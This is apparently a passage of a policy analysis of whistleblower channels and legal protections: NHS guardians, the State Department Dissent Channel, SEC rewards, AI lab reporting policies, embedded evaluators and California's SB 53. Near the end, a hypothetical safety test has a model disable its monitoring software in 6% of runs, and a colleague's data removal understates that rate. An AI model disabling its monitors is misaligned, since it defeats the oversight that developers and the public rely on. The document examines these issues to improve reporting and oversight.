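The simplest way for a hotline to fail is for nobody to use it. *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, an article reposted by NAVEX, says that many executive teams told compliance officers their goal was zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling staff that the hotline exists. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in this argument, but Edmondson's hospital study is consistent with it. Stubben and Welch add that executives have a reason to prefer fewer reports, because each one leaves a digital record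 that a court could later demand.

### Guardians in the English health service

In 2015 Robert Francis, who had led the Mid Staffordshire inquiries, reported that the culture of the National Health Service (NHS) did not always support staff who spoke up. His review led to Freedom to Speak Up guardians. Each NHS trust appoints at least one, and staff can approach them in confidence outside their line of management. The guardian presses for a response and makes sure the person hears back, but cannot order anyone to fix the problem. By March 2026 there were 1,519 guardians serving 820 organizations, according to the *Annual Report* (2026) of the National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported the guardians and collected their figures.

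The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) covers nine years, of which the table shows five:

| Year | Cases | About patient safety or quality | Anonymous | Person felt punished for speaking up | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 32.0% | 17.7% | 5.1% | not given |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 23.0% | 12.6% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 18.8% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
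| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 18.7% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 17.5% | 12.4% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

Cases have grown more than fivefold. Some of the growth comes from hospices, private providers and other bodies outside the trusts, but cases within trusts have also more than doubled since 2019/20. Patient safety cases roughly tripled but fell as a share of the total. Guardians, like company hotlines, mostly hear about how people at work treat each other. The most common subjects are now colleagues' attitudes or behavior and workers' own safety or wellbeing, each featuring in about 40% of cases.

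The figures in the last two columns may be too favorable. The 2.9% rate of punishment is far lower than in the surveys, where nearly half of reporters said they had suffered for reporting. But guardians may log a case before any retaliation has happened, and people who expect to suffer may never approach a guardian. The figures on speaking up again come from feedback, which only about 27 people gave in 2025/26 for every 100 who brought cases, and people who felt let down may not have responded. The share who answered "no" has barely changed since 2019/20, while the share who answered "I don't know" has grown from 6.5% to 14.3%.

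The NHS Staff Survey is better evidence because it also reaches people who have never spoken to a guardian. In 2025 its combined score on speaking up fell to a five-year low, and staff were much surer of their safety than of any result:

| Type of concern | Feel safe raising it | Expect the organization to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

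At least 15% of staff therefore feel safe reporting unsafe care but do not trust their employer to deal with it. More reassurance about confidentiality would not help them. The survey can't show whether guardians have helped, because every trust has one and so there is no comparison group. Confidence might have fallen further without them.

*Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness* (Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods, 2018) reports interviews with 51 people, most of them senior leaders in healthcare organizations. Early on, these interviewees thought the new policies would not be enough without "cultural engineering" as well.

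Critics most often say that guardians are not independent, because the trust that appoints a guardian may also be the subject of the complaint. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity, adds that some trusts give the role far more resources than others. The national office's records lend this some support. Of the 184 calls its support team took in 2025/26, 37% came from guardians who wanted help in their role, often because leaders gave them little backing or too little time. Strong guardians are probably rarest in trusts with hostile leaders, where they are most needed.

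The national office, the part of the system outside the trusts, closed on June 30, 2026. A government-commissioned review by Penny Dash had recommended closing it a year earlier, on the grounds that guardians were now established. Guardians remain a contractual requirement for 2026/27. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* explains who does what now. NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, supports the guardians' networks and collects data from trusts. Trusts are responsible for training their own guardians, and the quality regulator checks the arrangements when it inspects. The office's separate reviews of how well particular groups and organizations handle concerns have ended, and so has its public register of guardians. National data collection from family doctors and private providers has paused.

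NHS England says that many people it consulted thought the reviews had not had the intended impact, and that some welcomed the extra authority it would bring to supporting guardians. Patient Safety Learning replies that NHS England would be judging its own performance if it analysed staff survey results, and that inspections are too infrequent to catch problems at a trust. The Health Service Journal (2026) reported experts' warnings of a "chilling effect" on staff, but the new arrangements have not run long enough to test that prediction.

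### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have a channel for objecting to policy without accusing anyone of misconduct. The State Department created the Dissent Channel in 1971, after many of its staff had protested against the invasion of Cambodia. Under the department's Foreign Affairs Manual, American employees can use it to challenge a substantive foreign policy when ordinary channels have not given their view a proper hearing, but not to make personnel complaints. Messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, a small unit serving the secretary of state, which passes them to the department's leaders. The unit normally has to send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, and the rules forbid reprisals.

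Diplomats seldom use it. The usual count is 123 messages in the first four decades, or about three a year in a department with thousands of diplomats. The best-known cables did not do well:

- In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a protest by 20 American officials against their government's silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The policy did not change, and President Nixon and Henry Kissinger had Blood removed from his post.
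- In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government. John Kerry, the secretary of state, met some of them, but President Obama kept to his policy.
- In 2017 about 1,000 staff signed a cable against President Trump's ban on travelers from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House spokesman said they should "either get with the program or they can go".
- In July 2021, 23 staff at the Kabul embassy warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. Kabul fell a month later.

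Some accounts credit diplomats' dissent over Bosnia in the early 1990s with helping to bring about the American intervention that led to the 1995 peace agreement. But the massacre at Srebrenica and pressure from allies and Congress also pushed the United States to intervene, so nobody can say how much the dissent contributed.

The historian Hannah Gurman argued in *The Other Plumbers Unit* (2011) that the State Department's Dissent Channel largely served to contain dissent. The title refers to the "plumbers" whom the Nixon White House used to stop leaks. On this view, a diplomat who sends a cable and gets a polite answer feels heard and is less likely to resign or call a newspaper, so the department benefits even if it reconsiders nothing.

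The public record probably makes the channel look worse than it is. Cables are confidential, and people have more reason to leak one after the department has rejected it. A rejected cable also doesn't prove that the channel failed. The 51 diplomats may have been wrong about Syria, and a leader who reads an objection carefully and disagrees has done what the rules require. A fairer test would be to check, in a random sample of all the cables, whether the replies answered their arguments and whether the policy later changed. The department has the files, but opening them could discourage frank dissent. When a House committee subpoenaed the Kabul cable in 2023, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, resisted because he said staff would stop writing frankly. He eventually let committee members read it with the names removed.

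### Payment for information

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), whistleblowers share between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects. They can submit tips anonymously if they act through a lawyer. They don't have to tell their employer first, but doing so can raise the award. An unreasonable delay in reporting can lower it.

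| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The first three rows come from Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, and the last from Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Wang's headline does not fit the article's own figures, because $88 million for 27 people by August averages more than $3 million each, well above the 2025 average. Smaller awards later in the fiscal year, which ended on September 30, brought the average down to $2.4 million. The average is a poor guide to the typical award, because three people had received nearly 90% of the money awarded by August, and 14 had received less than $500,000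 each. Both articles come from the whistleblowers' side, Wang's from an advocacy outlet and Smoak's from a law firm that represents them. Smoak finds the SEC stingy but says the program appears to have the agency's strong support.

Few tips lead to an award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The agency made 48 awards that year, or about one for every 300 of the remaining 15,000 tips, although awards usually reward tips from earlier years. It also turned down 275 people who claimed an award that year. Because awards are a share of penalties, they depend on how many cases the agency brings and wins. The SEC (2026) reports that it filed 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026.

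Two people sending 12,000 tips shows that a reward program can attract a lot of noise, but rewards may not make tips worse overall, because there is no way to tell from the SEC's figures who would have written in without a reward. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, compares healthcare with other industries, using 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In healthcare, where the government is a major customer, insiders can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Employees brought 41% of the healthcare frauds to light, compared with 14% in other industries, and the researchers found no sign of more frivolous suits. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so money may not explain the whole gap.

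Laboratory experiments avoid that problem by offering rewards to some participants and not others. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that rewards made people more likely to report a lawbreaking manager and did little to displace their other motives. But participants in a laboratory don't risk their careers, and the experiments cannot show how a real regulator would cope with the extra reports.

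Some companies fear that rewards will tempt staff to skip the internal hotline. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints became a smaller share of hotline reports after the SEC's reward program became law in 2010. Employees may have taken those complaints to the SEC instead, but the share would also have fallen if personnel complaints grew faster.

A reward that depends on success does little for someone who expects no result. In the invented example of the nurse and the infusion pump, the nurse valued a repair at 100 units and expected speaking up to cost 11. Suppose a reward R is payable only if the report leads to action. The nurse speaks when:

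chance of action × (100 + R) > 11

If the chance of action is 10%, any reward above 10 units is enough to prompt a report, but if the chance is 2%, the reward has to exceed 450 units. An agency that rarely acts on tips would therefore have to offer much larger rewards to get the same reports as one that acts often.

### Which channels reduce fear and which make action likelier

| Channel | Who receives the report | What it does about fear | What it does about futility | Best available evidence |
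|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | The employer, through an outside firm | Can hide the reporter's name | Little, since the employer decides | Comparison of companies, using a vendor's records |
| Guardian | A colleague the employer appoints | Offers confidentiality and support | Presses for a response, cannot order one | Guardians' own case counts and a staff survey with no comparison group |
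| Dissent Channel | The department's leaders | Forbids reprisals, but leaders may see the names | Guarantees a reply | Individual cases, often leaked |
| SEC rewards | A regulator | Allows anonymity and may pay for a lost career | Reaches someone who can penalize the employer, though few tips lead to awards | Comparison between industries and laboratory experiments |

The evidence is strongest on whether people will report. Among these studies, only the reward experiments assigned people to conditions at random, and they measured willingness to speak, not whether anyone fixed the problem. The hotline study is the most informative about whether organizations act on reports, but it compared companies that differed in many other ways. The number of guardian cases and the SEC's award totals are self-reported. They show that people use the channels, but not whether most reports achieve anything.

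On paper, the SEC's program does the most to reduce both fear and futility, but it covers only violations of securities law that lead to large penalties. A nurse reporting a faulty pump could not use it, nor could a diplomat who thinks a policy is foolish. For most safety hazards, employees have only the hotline and the guardian, which make speaking up safer but give the recipient no power to act.

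The published guardian figures show how many people raised concerns, what the concerns were about, and whether those people would speak up again, but not how many concerns led to a change. Trusts could easily add that number. It would need an outside check, because a trust could inflate it by counting every meeting as a change.

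## Reporting channels and legal protection for AI lab staff

In October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first leading AI lab to publish its policy on internal reports. The policy relies partly on a hotline, and OpenAI decides what happens to each report, as employers do with other company hotlines. Staff can also report to government agencies, and some labs now have independent evaluators working in their offices.

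### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) applies to employees, contractors and interns. It divides reports into two kinds. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or creating a workplace hazard. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology might harm its customers, other people or society. Examples include weak safeguards against a known misuse, gaps in the launch process and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written rules for handling severe risks.

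The definition of an AI safety concern requires neither a broken law nor a minimum amount of harm, so it covers early warnings that American law mostly does not. But OpenAI handles these concerns less formally than misconduct:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the hotline | Colleagues and managers in ordinary discussion, or Compliance or the hotline |
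| What OpenAI tries to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| How it finds out | An investigation with documents and interviews | A review with experts, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation |
| Feedback | Acknowledgment within two business days and normally an update within 30 days | A message when the review ends, with no deadline |
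| Appeal | None described | None described |

After a safety review, Compliance may conclude that the appropriate people made the decision. Otherwise, it can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, since experts often disagree about safety and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule them. However, the appropriate person can still make a bad decision with the right information. Ed Pierson's warning about the 737 MAX factory reached the head of the program, so a review like this might have found nothing wrong.

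Deliberately breaking an AI safety policy counts as misconduct, so a report that a colleague knowingly broke the testing rules leads to an investigation, while a report that a test was too weak leads to a review. This gives staff a reason to accuse someone of bad faith when all they know is that a result looks wrong.

OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, takes anonymous reports. OpenAI says it cannot see technical data that might identify the sender but can exchange messages with them through the system.

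OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition. Some exclusion is necessary, because reporting a concern should not make anyone immune from criticism. But a manager who wanted to punish a critic would probably use a poor performance review.

Staff may also report to outside authorities, including Congress and the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. They may not otherwise reveal trade secrets. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI (2026) justified this limit partly by the technology's importance to national security.

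### The gaps AIWI found

AIWI, a charity that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed the 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy with outside experts and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five most critical. The policy grew from three pages to 13, and AIWI called it the most comprehensive from any leading lab. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI's comments arrived.

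AIWI welcomed the new deadlines for feedback, but OpenAI lists them only under misconduct, so a researcher with a safety concern may not be able to rely on them. AIWI also found several remaining gaps:

- The promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable beyond what the law already requires.
- It is unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and senior executives.
- Staff who disagree with an outcome have no stated way to appeal or to go directly to the board's committee.
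- Only the European appendix requires a reporter's consent before OpenAI discloses their identity.
- OpenAI does not commit to measuring how well the system works or to publishing the results.

AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down. But an employee deciding whether to report can rely only on what OpenAI has promised.

AIWI advises staff to see a lawyer before reporting anything serious, and warns that internal reports may carry more risk than external ones. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure doesn't show that internal reports are riskier. If 90% of whistleblowers report internally, they would account for 90% of retaliation cases even if both kinds of report were equally risky.

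### Policies at other labs

Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written commitments on managing catastrophic risk. This reporting policy is narrower than OpenAI's, since a model can be dangerous without breaking any of those commitments. As of January 2026, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies. Meta and Google's parent company did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would. All three companies may still have good internal channels, but outsiders, including job applicants, can't assess or compare them.

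AIWI also wants labs to publish how many reports they receive and what happened to them. OpenAI had not committed to this as of late 2025, and its January 2026 policy does not include it. California now requires the largest developers to give their directors a quarterly summary of certain safety reports and the company's responses, so those companies should already have some of the figures. They could publish totals without describing individual reports.

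### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a lab, might discover a problem that staff have not reported or that managers have dismissed. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun to receive access like an employee's. The six team members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but it can require certain redactions.

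METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

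OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of three arrangements show how much they vary:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests |
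| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about models used only internally |
| Can it disclose the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The details come partly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report publicly which access requests the company refused. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

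Sam Altman had promised employee-level access, but many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's program fell far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself says that its access is not "employee-like". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

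It is unclear whether staff can take a concern directly to an assessor. Transluce's published terms don't include a procedure for this, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a separate protocol for discussions with employees. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can't publish anything based on such discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

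This rule keeps rumors out of published reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over warnings from its own staff. An assessor could still use an employee's account to decide where to look. Transluce can take its own concerns directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. An employee's warning might reach the board this way if it fell within Transluce's assignment. At the Millstone nuclear plant, by contrast, the outside overseer had a duty to make sure workers' concerns reached the company or the regulator.

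### California's SB 53

California law matters most in the United States because most of the leading AI labs have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code bars employers from punishing employees for reporting a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it. In September 2025 the state added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which also helps whistleblowers.

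SB 53 makes more kinds of conduct illegal and therefore reportable. Its rules for large developers cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken these rules can report it, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

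SB 53 also protects some reports about dangers that don't involve breaking the law, but only if they come from "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court could read this definition as covering only the safety team or as covering everyone who works on information security. Contractors get no protection, even though labs often hire them to test models.

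The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk. In SB 53 this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.
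- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count, however much damage it does. The threshold also depends more on the size of the harm than on its probability, so a covered employee could report a material chance of 60 deaths, even a small one, but not a near certainty of 40.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month and brief their directors every quarter. The monthly update addresses the lack of feedback that discouraged nurses at Stafford and Riyadh. But LawAI points out that companies are not explicitly barred from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but an employee whom the company identifies and punishes needs "reasonable cause" to be protected.

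If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to the punishment, the burden of proof can shift to the employer, which must then show that it would have taken the same action without the report. The employee does not also have to prove that the company's stated reason was false. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have made its October 2026 dismissals anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, so a lawsuit is a much bigger deterrent for a company of OpenAI's size.

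### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, advisers and board members. The San Francisco Public Press found that lawmakers removed those groups in amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the details, and his office did not say who had asked for the changes.

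Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that broad protection was more likely to be used unfairly and that labs had legitimate worries about trade secrets. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the legal test, which requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but few engineers would be confident that a court would agree with their estimate of 50 casualties.

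An employee can report a misleading safety statement before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press reported that staff have protection only after an injury or if they predict a catastrophe, but this is too narrow, since the outlet's own comparison table lists violations of law as reportable. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the law but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post employees' rights at work.

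### Lawbreaking and danger as legal tests

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who reasonably suspected a violation of law. An alternative test is whether the employee reasonably believed there was a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. New York and Illinois use this test for private employers, and the federal government uses it for its own staff.

The words "specific" and "substantial" both limit what people can report. A general fear that AI is developing too fast is not specific, and a flaw that occasionally produces a rude answer is not substantial. A finding that a model gives dangerous medical advice could be both, even if no law forbids releasing the model. SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase but also requires a catastrophic risk, which excludes most such findings.

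The violation test is easier for courts to apply than the danger test, because they can compare a company's conduct with a written rule instead of deciding whether a danger was substantial. But LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* favors the danger test because a lab might lawfully release a model that its own evaluations had shown to be dangerous. California already protected reports of lawbreaking, so LawAI argues that further AI whistleblower laws there would add little unless they covered dangers that broke no law.

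Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply the danger test to AI staff across the United States and extend it to national security. It would protect both internal and external reports, and bar contracts that force employees to take retaliation disputes to private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the amendment would also cover contractors, while a broader draft called the Great American AI Act has weaker protections.

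None of these proposals had become law by August 2026, and Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December. The amendment can protect people only if the final bill includes it.

### European rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects reports about breaches of European law in many fields, and its AI Act adds protections for people who work with AI companies. In late 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting AI concerns, according to Transformer. Staff can go to an authority without first telling their employer. If they report internally, the directive gives the company seven days to acknowledge the report and up to three months to give feedback.

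European law is broader than California's, since it also protects contractors and covers reports of lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. In limited circumstances, it also protects people who go to the press. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, these include when the public is in imminent danger, or when someone has already reported to the company or an authority and it did not take appropriate action in time.

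An American employee could probably report to European regulators but would have much more trouble using European law to get back a job in San Francisco.

### A misreported safety test

Suppose a lab in San Francisco tests whether a new model can disable the software that monitors it. The model succeeds in 30 of 500 runs (6%). A colleague decides that a software fault spoiled 50 runs, including 26 successes, and removes them. The summary for the launch meeting reports 4 successes in 450 runs (0.9%). A researcher on the testing team has examined the 50 runs and thinks most were valid. The colleague may be right, but even if not, no law clearly forbids a bad decision about data.

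The researcher would normally raise the problem with the colleague first and then with a manager. OpenAI would treat it as an AI safety concern, and a review by Compliance could work well because the people deciding on the launch had not seen the 6% figure. If the researcher accused the colleague of deliberately breaking the testing rules, OpenAI would investigate it as misconduct, but nothing so far supports that accusation. An anonymous report would do little to hide the researcher's identity if only four people knew about the missing runs.

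Whether California law protects the researcher depends largely on what the lab did with the 0.9% figure. If the lab published it in the safety report that accompanies a new model, the report might be materially misleading about catastrophic risk, which would violate SB 53. The researcher would need reasonable cause to believe this but would not have to be right.

If the figure appeared only in the internal summary, there may be no violation to report. Removing valid runs could still violate the lab's published framework if it promises to give decision-makers complete results. Otherwise, to be protected, the researcher would have to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to see a specific danger of catastrophe. The statutory list includes a model escaping its developer's control, but 26 disputed test runs are weak evidence of whether more than 50 people could be killed or injured.

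| Whom the researcher tells | Does OpenAI's policy allow it? | California protection if the lab published the figure | California protection if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager or Compliance | Yes | Probably | Only for a broken framework or a catastrophic danger |
| The state attorney general | Yes | Probably | Only for a broken framework or a catastrophic danger |
| A member of Congress | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
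| An embedded assessor | Depends on the agreed scope and rules | Probably none | Probably none |
| A journalist | Not if it reveals confidential information | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

It is uncertain whether SB 53 protects reports to Congress, because the law covers reports to a "federal authority", which LawAI says may not include members of Congress. If the lab had also given investors the 0.9% figure, the researcher might have a case to take to the Securities and Exchange Commission. But the Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the agency's reward program, does not protect people from retaliation if they have reported only internally.

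The law therefore protects the researcher most firmly after the lab has published the figure, probably around launch day. By then, the people at the launch meeting have already relied on the figure. Under Grassley's bill, the researcher could report earlier by arguing that a model that disables its monitor 6% of the time is a substantial and specific danger.

### The case for confidentiality

The lab would have good reasons to keep this dispute out of the press. The test logs might help attackers or competitors by showing how the monitor works and how the model disabled it. If the colleague was right about the software fault, a public claim that the model escapes monitoring 6% of the time would be false and would unfairly damage the colleague's reputation.

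LawAI adds that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Labs would then have less reason to invest in research, and dangerous information could spread further.

These arguments are strong against publishing the details but weaker against giving them to a regulator that can keep them secret. SB 53 already provides some of this secrecy by exempting covered employees' reports from California's public records law, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. But it does not require the attorney general's office to keep the whistleblower's name confidential.

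Since 2016, federal trade secret law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger without suspecting a violation might therefore have SB 53's protection against dismissal but not this immunity. Congress could extend the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

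Even a secure government channel needs an official with the power to act on reports. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make companies change their plans. A researcher could make a protected report about a lawful launch to an official who has no clear power to delay it.
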